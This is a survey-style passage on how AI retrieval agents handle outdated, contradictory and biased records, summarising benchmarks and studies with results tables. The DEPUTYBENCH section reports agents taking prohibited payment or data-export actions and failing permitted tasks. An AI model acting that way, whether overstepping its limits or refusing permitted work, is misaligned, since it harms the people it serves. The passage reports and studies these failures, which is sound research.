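A company can keep a register of which record replaced which, but the register will probably miss some replacements. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when a model consults a register with gaps. The test used documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet as numbered RFCs and indexes those that newer RFCs have replaced.

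The models judged answers that cited an RFC. For each of 48 cases in which one RFC had replaced another, the researchers wrote one wrong answer, which cited the replaced RFC, and three correct ones. One correct answer cited the successor, another cited the replaced RFC as of a date before its replacement, and the third cited a different old RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A judge that objected to every old RFC would catch the wrong answers but also reject some correct ones.

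The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs in each pair, but not the sentences that stated the replacement. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37, and Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, caught 31. They hardly ever objected to the old RFC when the question concerned an earlier date. However, each judge wrongly reported 6 to 9 of the 48 updated RFCs as replaced, and in every case the two documents had nearly identical titles.

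The researchers then added a line from a register. If the line was correct, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 wrong answers. They also removed half of the replacements from the register, so that its line on those RFCs reported them as still in force. These are the numbers of wrong answers that each judge caught among the 24 cases with a missing entry:

| What the judge saw | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
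|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two texts only | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Texts and a line reading "in force" | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Texts and a line reading "no replacement recorded" | 10 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Texts, "in force" and a warning that the register is incomplete | 23 | 22 | 17 | 5 |

Although the line "no replacement recorded" was true, the judges still missed most of the replacements they could have worked out from the texts. With the warning, the three stronger judges regained most of the catches they had lost, but they also went back to raising false alarms about updated RFCs, even though the register was correct about those. This suggests that the warning led them to disregard the register rather than weigh it against the texts.

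Shah and colleagues tested judges that had both documents in view when assessing finished answers, and they used one well-organized public collection. An agent that has found only record A would have no second text to compare with the register. Still, the result is a reason for some caution about stated end dates. Correct information about validity helps a great deal, but an incomplete register that looks authoritative can be worse than none. If the purchasing company has registered only some of its replacements, it should at least tell the agent that the register is incomplete.

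A gap in a register can also last only a few days or weeks. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a US credit product. One agent kept applying an old identity-check policy while the new version was awaiting human approval for the agents' index. The paper is inconsistent about the cause. Its summary table lists the approval delay as the cause, but its main text describes the approval step as a remedy introduced after the failure.

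In either case, checking that an agent used the latest *approved* version would not catch the problem, because the old policy remains the latest approved version until someone approves its successor. The paper's formal rule for each use of a policy is stricter:

approved(p) ∧ effective(p, t)

A policy is valid only if it is approved and in effect at the relevant time. For this rule to work, the company has to enter the old policy's end date as soon as the new policy takes effect, even if the new text is still waiting for approval. Until the new text is approved, the agent has no valid policy to apply and can send the case to a person.

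### Ranking by date and by version

Stale records do less harm if the search ranks them below their replacements. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four documents most similar to the question and gives each one a score:

score = (similarity + recency) / 2 + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the document and the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance, and 0 otherwise.

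Because the recency score is scaled to the date range of the whole index, one very old document can shrink a new document's advantage. If the company's index runs from 1985 to 2025, B has a recency score of 1 and A has 37/40, or 0.925. Half the difference is less than 0.04. If B contained no language about replacing A, A would still rank above B if its cosine similarity were 0.08 higher.

With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant, but the outdated documents still overturned 53–61% of the correct answers. With no dates, three of the four rates fell by 1 to 4 points and the other rose by 1.1, and none of these changes was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never picked the current document in any of the four subjects, which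 was worse than ranking by similarity alone.

A company's records can easily have wrong dates. If someone edits the onboarding guide, record C, its file date becomes newer than B's, although it still contains A's rule. Even correct dates would not help with the signature policy from 2009 or the question about 2023, because the right record in both cases is old.

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) instead describes a system that records the order of a document's versions. During indexing, a language model reads the title and version number from each document's first pages. The system then groups the versions of each document, links them in order and stores every chunk with its version number. It also compares neighboring versions, so it can record changes missing from any changelog. A language model then classifies each question as being about a document's content, the list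 of versions or a change between them, so the system can restrict its search to the right version.

The researchers tested VersionRAG on 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation and release notes. With DeepSeek-R1 70B as the language model, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly, against 58% for ordinary RAG and 64% for GraphRAG, which builds a network of the things that documents mention. On the 20 questions about the content of a specific version, VersionRAG scored 100% and ordinary RAG 55%. On the 10 about undocumented changes, VersionRAG scored 60%, while the other methods scored between 0 and 10%. The advantage was smaller with Llama 3 8B, a weaker language model, which scored 55% with VersionRAG and 47% with ordinary RAG.

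This method suits software documentation unusually well because version numbers are explicit and a question can specify one, such as how a function behaves in Node.js 20.19.0. An employee who asks about a purchase of 8,000 mentions neither A nor B, so the system must determine which is in force today. Choosing the latest version works only if that version has already taken effect. The onboarding guide (C) would cause another difficulty because it contains a copy of the purchasing policy's rule but is not a version of the policy. Linking A to B would not reveal that C is also out of date.

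### Records from neighboring years

An annual financial statement doesn't go out of date as a record of its own year, but it is the wrong source for a question about another year. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ben Faircloth of the AI company Seekr tested AI models on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Given only the correct statement, Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 92.5%. When similar statements from other years were included, the scores fell to 85.0% and 87.5%. When the system had to search all the statements, accuracy on the questions it answered was 37.1% and 30.4%.

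Most of the loss therefore came from retrieving the wrong statement. Some confusion remained when the correct statement was in the context, but Llama answered only eight fewer questions correctly and Qwen four, which is too small a difference to support a firm conclusion. Both models are also well behind current ones.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer agents on a similar archive. It has 70 questions about 1,435 scanned Treasury publications from 1793 to 2024, most of them annual statements. The instructions explain how the file names show the year and require the agent to use the latest revision of a figure unless the question specifies otherwise. Ten agents searched the archive through a file-sharing service's tools and read the scans with an outside text-recognition service. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 64.8% of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Terra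 did worst, at 16.7%.

Misread digits caused 36% of failed attempts, more than any other cause. The next most common causes were running out of time and reporting a printed figure that the table's own totals contradicted. The benchmark's builders had listed 303 wrong answers that they thought plausible, some taken from a neighboring year or another edition, but agents gave only 20 of these. The agents typically found a volume by its file name and passed it to the text reader within a minute.

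Confusion between years thus seems to have been a minor problem for these agents. Stronger models and clear file names probably both helped, but the questions and documents differ too much from Seekr's for us to separate the two effects. File names would not help an agent in the same way on a shared drive with three files named "purchasing policy final".

### Agents that can look for a newer rule

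Unlike the models in the poisoning study, an agent with search tools can check whether a rule has changed. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) includes a case very close to the purchasing example. A supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but the agent can find a notice that lowers it to 50,000. In one version, the notice is already in effect, so an agent that ignores it wrongly approves the payment. In the other, the notice takes effect later, so an agent that always applies the newest rule wrongly withholds approval.

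The benchmark has 79 basic tasks, which also cover matters such as privacy and fraud. Across all of them, the agents' results were as follows:

| Model | Took a prohibited action | Failed to complete a permitted task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 4 | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 37.3% | 9.4% |

These results are encouraging for the strongest models, but Zhao and Lin do not report separate scores for handling outdated rules. The payment request also tells the agent to carry out the approval check, whereas an employee who asks whether one quote is enough may not give that instruction. Some failures involved revisions. In one run of a data-export task, the agent read a policy but missed the revision it depended on, and also undercounted earlier exports.

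In a follow-up with six models, one privacy task combined a policy revision with a running count. Agents took the prohibited action in 2 of 18 runs when the records showed it was not allowed. When the researchers hid the deciding evidence, agents went ahead in 14 of 36 runs. Searching helps only if the newer rule is available, or if the agent stops when it can't establish which rule applies.

These tests use invented companies, and there is little public evidence from real ones. In March 2026, Amazon acknowledged that one of several recent outages on its retail site involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a dispute over how much AI contributed to the wider series of incidents. The Financial Times reported that an internal document first listed AI-assisted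 changes as a factor, but that the reference was removed before a meeting about the outages. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It also says its own systems let one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon has not published the wiki page or said whether a corrected version existed, so it is unclear whether the tool missed a newer record or had none to find.

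## Records that contradict each other

If the purchasing agent finds record B as well as A, C and D, its context contains two limits, 5,000 and 10,000, and the agent has to decide which one to give the employee. How it should decide depends on why the records disagree.

### Why records disagree

Two records contradict each other on a question if they give answers that cannot both be right. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026), a study of one US police department's policies, uses a narrower test for rules, under which two rules conflict if nobody could satisfy both. That test would not count A and B in the purchasing case as conflicting, because a buyer who collects two quotes for a purchase of 8,000 breaks neither. But they give opposite answers to the employee who wants to know whether one quote is enough.

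Contradictions arise for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different answer:

| Why the records disagree | Example | What the agent should answer |
|---|---|---|
| One record replaces another | Policy B replaces policy A | The rule in force on the date in question |
| One record is wrong | An invoice says 8,000 and a note about it says 800 | The correct figure, with a warning about the other |
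| The records have different scopes | One limit applies at head office and another at a subsidiary | Both limits, and where each applies |
| The organization has not settled the matter | Finance counts delivery charges toward the limit and the legal team does not | That the question is open, and who can decide it |

Differences in scope are easy to mistake for errors, because a chunk can omit the words that limit a statement. In an example from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), web search snippets about when Toyota "first came" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles show that the dates refer to different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a first car. Some researchers still count differences in scope as contradictions. *Privacy Washing* (2026) counts a privacy policy as contradictory because it promises to obtain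 authorization and then lists a case where authorization is not needed, though a lawyer would probably call that a rule with an exception.

### Whether models recognize the reason

Cattan and colleagues tested whether language models can tell such cases apart. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions, each with about nine web search results on average. Two annotators independently labeled whether and why the results for each question disagreed, and a third reviewed the labels. The conflict categories roughly match the four in the table. "Outdated information" (62 questions) corresponds to replacement, "misinformation" (5) to error, "complementary information" (115) to different scopes, and "conflicting opinions" (115) to unsettled matters. The other 161 questions had no conflict.

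Five models chose the right category for 53–65% of the questions. The researchers also had models answer the questions, and used another model to judge whether each answer treated the conflict appropriately. For example, an answer should give the newest figure if the others are outdated, but should present both sides if experts disagree. The judge agreed with people on 89% of a sample of 100 answers. These are the percentages of appropriate answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, which did best with an ordinary prompt:

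| Category | Ordinary prompt | Model names the category first | Prompt gives the correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

With an ordinary prompt, the model often gave only one side of an open dispute, or gave both but strongly favored one. When there was a single correct answer, it made the opposite mistake and hedged or listed several possibilities. Supplying the correct category of disagreement raised the share of appropriate answers by about 24 percentage points on average across all the models tested, so the models could usually give the right sort of answer once told why the sources disagreed. Asking a model to name the category itself raised the share by about 9 points, even though it often named the wrong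 one.

These models are now well behind the best, and the researchers drew the questions from collections they expected to produce conflicts. The benchmark also includes only five cases of misinformation, so it provides almost no evidence about errors. Cattan and colleagues suggest that web search engines rank unreliable pages lower. A company's own search usually has no comparable filter, so errors may well be more common there. Someone inside a company can often settle a dispute, though. A balanced summary is a good answer to a question that divides medical researchers, but an employee who has to place an order needs to know whom to ask.

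### Failing to find the correction and failing to use it

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests conflicts in records much more like a company's. It simulates 30 workplace projects based on public papers and reports. Language models planned each project's events, such as someone posting a wrong figure and a colleague correcting it, and then wrote the resulting messages, emails, notes and reports. The benchmark keeps every earlier version, for a total of 7,140 records, including 1,415 images such as slides and PDF pages.

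Of the benchmark's 1,613 questions, 424 concern conflicts, split equally between two types. Cross-source questions ask which of several inconsistent records is right, or where they disagree. For example, a test score is 57.0 in a tracker but 75.0 in the notes of a Monday meeting. Temporal questions ask what the records showed at some point, such as what a deadline was before someone moved it. Both types mainly involve errors and replacements, so the benchmark provides little evidence about differences in scope or unsettled matters.

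For each question, an embedding model retrieved 10 or 50 records, and a language model answered from them in a single pass. These are the percentages of correct answers from four of the ten models:

| Model | Cross-source, 10 records | Cross-source, 50 records | Temporal, 10 records | Temporal, 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.3 | 55.2 | 32.5 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.8 | 46.7 | 30.2 | 54.2 |
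| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.6 | 35.8 | 20.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 12.7 | 19.3 | 13.2 | 16.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score of the ten models tested, which did not include GPT 6 Astra or any Claude model. With 10 records, it correctly answered 67.5% of the questions that only required finding a stated fact, about twice its score on questions about conflicting records.

When records conflict, a wrong answer can mean that the search missed the correction or that the model had it and did not use it properly. The scores combine these failures, but comparing them gives a minimum for each. When the search returned 50 records instead of 10, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.9 points higher on cross-source questions and 23.6 points higher on temporal ones. So at least 30% of its cross-source failures with 10 records, and 35% of its temporal ones, disappeared with 50. The true share of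 retrieval failures is probably higher, because 50 records were often still not enough. On average across all the answerable questions, the search found 41.3% of the required records when it returned 10, 57.0% with 50 and 64.8% with 100. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy rose from 52.6% to 68.0% and then 75.9%.

Conflict questions also need more records than most and more often require both text and images. Cross-source questions need 2.2 records on average and temporal questions 2.9, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 for the types of answerable question without conflicts. Across questions with and without conflicts, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy with 10 records was 83.3% on those that needed one text record and 51.5% on those that needed several. Its low score on conflict questions is therefore partly due to a general difficulty with finding and combining records.

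Comparing models that read the same records can reveal failures that occur despite sufficient evidence. With 50 records, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 55.2% of the cross-source questions correctly, and Qwen3.5-2B answered 19.3% correctly. Unless GPT-5.6 Sol was guessing, Qwen3.5-2B failed on at least 35.9% of the questions even though the records contained enough evidence to answer them. This comparison cannot show how often GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite having enough evidence.

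Individual failures suggest that stronger models have some trouble too. In one case, someone moved a deadline from September 1 at 20:00 to September 2 at 18:00. A model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked for the deadline before the change, it gave the new one again. In another, a revised memo corrected an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a row with the value 23. When asked for the new row's value, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34, the corrected interview count.

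The 20 questions about superseded documents in EnterpriseRAG-Bench point more clearly to retrieval. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers for every search method. Sun and colleagues report these results:

| Search method | Required documents found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 82.5% | 90% |
| Agent exploring files with shell commands | 72.5% | 80% |
| Vector search | 55.0% | 60% |

The share of correct answers closely follows the share of documents found. With keyword search, GPT-5.4 did better on these questions than on the whole benchmark, where it answered 68.8% correctly. There are only twenty questions, and they are easier than Lee and colleagues' because the records are all text and the latest value is always right. A model that just uses the newest document will do well.

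Strong models thus seem able to handle cases where one document simply replaces another, provided they are given both. The judges in Shah and colleagues' test of internet standards mostly could. Models may still struggle if a question is about an earlier state or if several corrections overlap.

### What contradictory passages do to an answer

In the tests above, the builders know which answer is correct. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) examines a messier case, in which models answer questions about medicines from research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. The researchers asked six questions about each of 1,476 medicines from Australia's drug regulator, including how to use the medicine and what side effects it has. The reference answers came from the regulator's leaflets for consumers.

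To measure contradiction, the researchers compared similar sentences from each pair of abstracts with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model that estimates whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair's score was the highest probability of contradiction found between two sentences. Each abstract's score was the average of its pair scores with all the other abstracts retrieved for the question. Five models then answered the question from each of three sets of five abstracts: those ranked highest by a score based mainly on similarity to the question, the least contradictory, and the most contradictory.

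The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-3 (270 million parameters) | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |

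Javadi and colleagues conclude that contradictions lower ROUGE-1 by an average of 18.2%, but their table gives a drop of about 12% from the most similar abstracts to the most contradictory. Even 12% overstates the effect, because the most contradictory abstracts are also less relevant to the question. Comparing the least and most contradictory sets is fairer, since the researchers chose neither for relevance. In that comparison, ROUGE-1 fell by only about 4% on average, and a measure of similarity in meaning fell by about 2%.

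The effect went in the same direction for all five models, so contradictions probably did make the answers slightly worse. But none of these scores measures whether an answer is correct. An answer that gets the dose wrong can still share most of its words with the leaflet, and a correct answer in different words would score badly. The classifier may also have counted two trials as contradictory when they studied different groups of patients. The study therefore doesn't show how often contradictory abstracts lead to harmful advice.

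### Three records against one

In the purchasing company, three records give a limit of 10,000 and one gives 5,000. It is tempting to count them, and sometimes counting is reasonable. Suppose that the limit must be one of these figures, that both are equally likely to begin with, and that each record is independently right with probability 0.8. The odds in favor of 10,000 are then the probability of seeing these four records if the limit is 10,000, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is 5,000:

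(0.8³ × 0.2) / (0.2³ × 0.8) = 0.1024 / 0.0064 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 mean a 94% chance that the limit is 10,000. However, C and D are copies of A. Their authors would have written 10,000 whether A was right or wrong, so the copies add no evidence. That leaves A against B:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1

The odds fall to 1 to 1. Even a suspicion of copying makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that C's author copied A and a 50% chance that the author checked the limit independently. The probability that C agrees with A is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if 10,000 is right, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is wrong. C therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, whereas an independent record would multiply them by 4. If the same is true of D, the odds are 2.25 to 1.

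An agent can't tell from the text which of these calculations applies, since a copied sentence and an independent one may read the same. Archival provenance can show the difference. If someone prepared C as training material and took the figure from A, C should not count separately. Records by different authors may still share a source. For example, a sales report and a warehouse report may both take a delivery date from the same tracking system. A driver's signed receipt and a customer's email about the delivery would together be much better evidence than those two reports, since each comes from someone who was there.

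Even odds are still the wrong result for the purchase of 8,000. The calculation treats the limit as an unknown fact that the four records describe with varying accuracy, but B's approval set the limit at 5,000. Once the agent has confirmed that B is valid and covers this purchase, the limit is 5,000 regardless of how many copies of A there are.

Counting the records on each side is most useful for errors of fact, provided the records are independent. It cannot show which of two limits applies to a subsidiary or settle a question the organization has left open. If finance has sent twelve emails about delivery charges and the legal team has sent two, that may only mean that finance sends more email.

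### Repetition, source labels and position

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether repetition and a source's identity sway language models. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organizations, so the models could not know the facts from training. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they labeled the tables with invented sources. They showed every pair in both orders, since models tend to favor an answer because of its position.

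All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one without. Overall, government agencies ranked first, newspapers next, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models preferred both types of institution to both types of individual. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Models could switch from a more credible source's claim to a less credible source's claim when the latter appeared more than once. The researchers developed a further training method that reduced this effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

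Most of the models rarely declined to choose, even though the tables gave them no good basis for choosing. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B gave it 1.5%. Asking a model which source it found more credible also didn't always predict which one it would favor. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the reverse of the one the model had shown when answering questions.

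For the purchasing company, this is a reason to keep the issuer's name with each chunk, since a model may give more weight to a policy from the finance department than to an unattributed chat message. But the name may not be enough if C and D repeat A's figure. Grouping the copies with A would help, because the model would then see the rule once, with its original source. Schuster and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open models from 2024 and 2025, so newer commercial models may not be equally swayed by repetition.

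Position can also affect whether a model notices a contradiction. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) inserted contradictory documents into sets of retrieved documents, either close together or far apart. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy at detecting them was 18.8 points higher when they were far apart. When the prompt asked the model to think step by step, the difference shrank to 0.7 points. The effect may have mostly disappeared in current models, since they commonly reason before they answer.

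### Finding contradictions automatically

An organization could look for contradictions and resolve them before an agent reads the records, but the number of passage pairs to compare grows quickly. A collection of N passages has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 passages. The police department that Baker and colleagues studied has only about 84 policy documents, but they contain 19,737 passages and so about 195 million pairs.

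Policy Central, the system they built, offers two ways to reduce this number. The first retrieves the passages most similar to each passage and asks a language model to judge those pairs. In the second, a reviewer chooses documents, and the system compares every section of one with a list of the requirements in another. A cheap model screens the sections, and a stronger model checks whatever the cheap one flags.

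The researchers tested both on 302 pairs of real policy sections, 26 of which conflict. When they supplied the pair, the screening method identified 88.5% of the conflicts, and so did a single simple prompt to Llama 3.3 70B. When the system had to find the pair itself, the screening method's recall fell to 61.5%. For the similarity method, Baker and colleagues estimated recall by multiplying the share of conflicting pairs that the search finds by the share that the model then judges correctly:

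0.571 × 0.731 = 0.418

The multiplication assumes that hard-to-find pairs are no harder to judge than others, and the search figure comes from only 14 conflicts. That figure is low because similarity search can miss conflicts between rules that share little wording. It works well on two rules with nearly the same wording, such as one requiring two hours of annual refresher training and another requiring four. But it missed the conflict between a rule that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty and a rule that officers must wear it on extra-duty jobs. The 26 known conflicts came from an automated search whose results the researchers then checked, so the department may have others that neither method could be tested on.

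These methods are still cheap compared with reading everything. One pass over the whole library with the similarity method took five minutes and cost $13. The researchers estimate that comparing a single document with the whole library by the screening method would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80. The screening method is designed to flag too much, so a person has to review its results.

Other results also suggest that finding the right documents is a large part of the problem. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026) reports a score of 0.97 for detecting conflicts on tasks where its system retrieved 98% of the relevant documents. But the system had extracted only 80% of the requirements in its source documents, so it could miss conflicts involving the other 20%.

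The rate of false alarms varies a great deal with the method and the documents. *LegalWiz* (2025) planted contradictions in generated legal documents. An NLI classifier found 81.6% of the contradictions within a document, but only 37.3% of the passages it flagged were real cases. A language model found 76.3%, and 74.4% of the passages it flagged were real. Real documents seem to be harder. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tried two language models with several prompts on ten privacy policies. Only 18 of the 120 contradictions they reported were real, and the best combination of model and prompt was right in 26.3% of its reports. Two older specialized tools found no real contradictions. NLI classifiers can also miss many contradictions in real documents. In the pilot for *Privacy Washing*, one failed to flag 89% of the pairs that a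 language model judged to be contradictions.

Comparing records in pairs would also miss some contradictions even if search were better. Gokul and colleagues describe "conditional" contradictions, in which two documents are compatible until a third rules out one of them. For example, one record at the purchasing company might let the marketing team buy software with one quote, while another requires three quotes for IT purchases. These conflict only if a third record classifies marketing software as an IT purchase. Checking every set of three records would take far more comparisons than checking every pair.

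Gokul and colleagues instead gave models the whole set of retrieved documents at once. The most accurate, Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, found only 56.6% of the contradictions of all types, but it was right 95.1% of the time when it reported one. These models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably find more. People were also unreliable. Two expert annotators read examples that were all supposed to contain a contradiction, but found one in only 17 of the 40 conditional cases. A language model had written those cases, so some may not have contained a real contradiction. For the simpler types, the annotators found 84 of 100, and the researchers reread the other 16 and concluded that they were also contradictions.

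## Records that are biased or missing

An agent can sometimes catch a stale or contradictory record by comparing it with another one. Comparison often fails to reveal bias, because every record in a biased collection can be accurate and current, and perhaps nobody wrote down the evidence that would lead to a different conclusion.

### Wording, coverage and silence

Suppose a company has two warehouses, North and South, and forklift drivers had 40 near misses at each last year. North's manager filed reports on 36 of them and South's manager on 10. Someone asks an AI agent which warehouse most needs a safety inspection, and the agent recommends North because it has more reports. All 46 reports may be correct, but the number from each warehouse depends on its manager's reporting habits as well as on how many near misses occur.

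Coverage is biased when a collection over-represents some people or events. Biased wording is a flaw in a single record, such as writing that a driver "claims" the brakes failed when nobody had a reason to doubt it. An archival silence is a gap in the records about people or events that exists because people did not record or keep the information. For example, if managers never report near misses by agency drivers, the collection will have no record of them.

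Whether coverage is biased depends on the question the records are used to answer. The 46 reports are a good source on what happened in each near miss but a bad one for comparing the warehouses. They can be impartial in Jenkinson's sense and still mislead someone who uses them for that comparison.

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) distinguish data that misrepresent the world from data that accurately reflect an unequal world. Personnel files that show few women in senior posts may be accurate. An agent that infers from accurate files what a good candidate looks like may still favor men, and the files would contain no errors to correct.

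### Four points where silences enter

The best-known account of silences comes from the Haitian-American anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), he asked why Western historians had paid so little attention to the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people defeated France and founded a state. He argued that silences enter when people make sources, when they assemble sources into archives, when they retrieve them to construct a narrative, and when they decide in retrospect what was significant. His account applies readily to a company's personnel files on harassment:

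| Point | How a silence could enter |
|---|---|
| Making | An employee tells a manager about harassment, and the manager writes nothing down |
| Assembling | The personnel department keeps formal complaints but deletes those that employees withdraw |
| Retrieving | A search for "harassment" misses a note that describes a "personality clash" |
| Interpreting | An agent finds two complaints about the same person and reports "no clear pattern" |

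Trouillot thought that silences in records differ in kind, so no single method uncovers them all. Searching with more words might find a note about a personality clash, and a different retention rule would save withdrawn complaints, but no search can recover a conversation that nobody recorded. An agent also retrieves and interprets the records itself, so it can add silences of its own.

At each point, powerful people are better able than others to get their version written down and kept. Jo and Gebru note that archives traditionally focused on governments and social elites, and began to document other people's lives in earnest only with the rise of social history in the 1960s. Some gaps are deliberate. For example, Gestapo officers burned their organization's records at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution.

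### Why this bias is hard to detect

Unreported events are harder to detect than outdated or contradictory records. An outdated policy usually has a newer version, and contradictory records can be compared with each other, but South's 30 unreported near misses left no such evidence in the records. No later report will replace the ten existing ones, and a system that checks dates, versions and contradictions would find nothing wrong with them. Finding the gap requires a source that doesn't depend on managers' decisions about what to report, such as impact sensors on the forklifts or repair bills.

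Unfair treatment can also lead to a record that is accurate but incomplete. Pain News Network's *Doctors More Likely to Use Negative Terms for Sickle Cell Patients* describes research in which patients with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, were less likely to follow medical advice if they had experienced discrimination in health care. A doctor may correctly record that one of these patients did not follow advice, and checking the facts would confirm the entry, even though it leaves out part of the cause.

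Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved, so flaws in those records can affect its forecasts. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford, examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed such software while under official scrutiny for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful policing. An accurate arrest record from an unlawful campaign of stops can still reflect where officers went more than where crime happened. The paper documented the risk that such records fed the systems, most directly in Chicago, but did not measure how much they distorted particular forecasts.

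Later that year, Chicago abandoned its list of people supposedly at risk of involvement in shootings. In 2020, Los Angeles stopped using the forecasting program PredPol, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing. Since February 2025, the European Union has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places. Police forces have meanwhile begun to use language models on written material. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that if officers' statements contain language that blames victims, the models could repeat it, but the paper does not measure this effect.

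### How wording changes medical decisions

The best evidence on biased wording comes from medicine. In *Do Words Matter* (2018), Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues randomly gave 413 medical students and residents either a neutral or a stigmatizing note about the same hypothetical man with sickle cell disease, who was in an emergency department with severe pain. In examples from Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018), the neutral note describes him as "in obvious distress", while the stigmatizing note has "appears to be in distress" and adds that he is "narcotic dependent".

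The journal later revised the results in *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019). On a 7-to-35 scale of attitudes toward the patient, readers of the stigmatizing note averaged 20.3 and readers of the neutral note 25.1. Only residents rated how intensively they would treat his pain, and their averages on a 2-to-7 scale were 4.7 and 5.3, respectively. The study involved one invented patient and trainees at one medical center, but because readers were randomly assigned a note, the notes probably caused the difference.

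Two members of that team, Mary Catherine Beach and Somnath Saha, later helped run a similar test on language models. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each note with wording that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. They also varied details such as the patient's name, age and gender, so each model answered 1,920 queries per condition. The nine models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each chose among four treatment options. The most dismissive option scored 0, the two intermediate options scored 50 and the most comprehensive scored 100.

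All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care after reading the stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the recommendations significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Wording that expressed doubt lowered the treatment scores most. Stigmatizing wording had a much larger effect than the patient's demographic details, so a test that changed only the patient's race or gender would have missed most of the problem.

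The paired notes match only on items such as vital signs and laboratory results, although Huang and colleagues state that they contain the same objective facts. The stigmatizing sickle cell note adds that the patient has been "cussing at nurse" and describes him as "poorly compliant" with a drug, where the neutral note records that he could not get his last refill. Some of the effect may therefore come from differences in information. More intensive care also isn't always better, so the scores show that the notes changed the recommendations, but not that every change was a mistake.

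Deleting all such wording could also remove information that doctors need. Saha told Undark in *The Invisible Effect Medical Notes Could Have on Care* (2023) that doctors need to record when a patient isn't taking a medicine, because the next doctor might otherwise prescribe too much. A note that the patient could not get a refill would give the next doctor that warning, along with an idea of how to address the problem.

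### Finding biased wording

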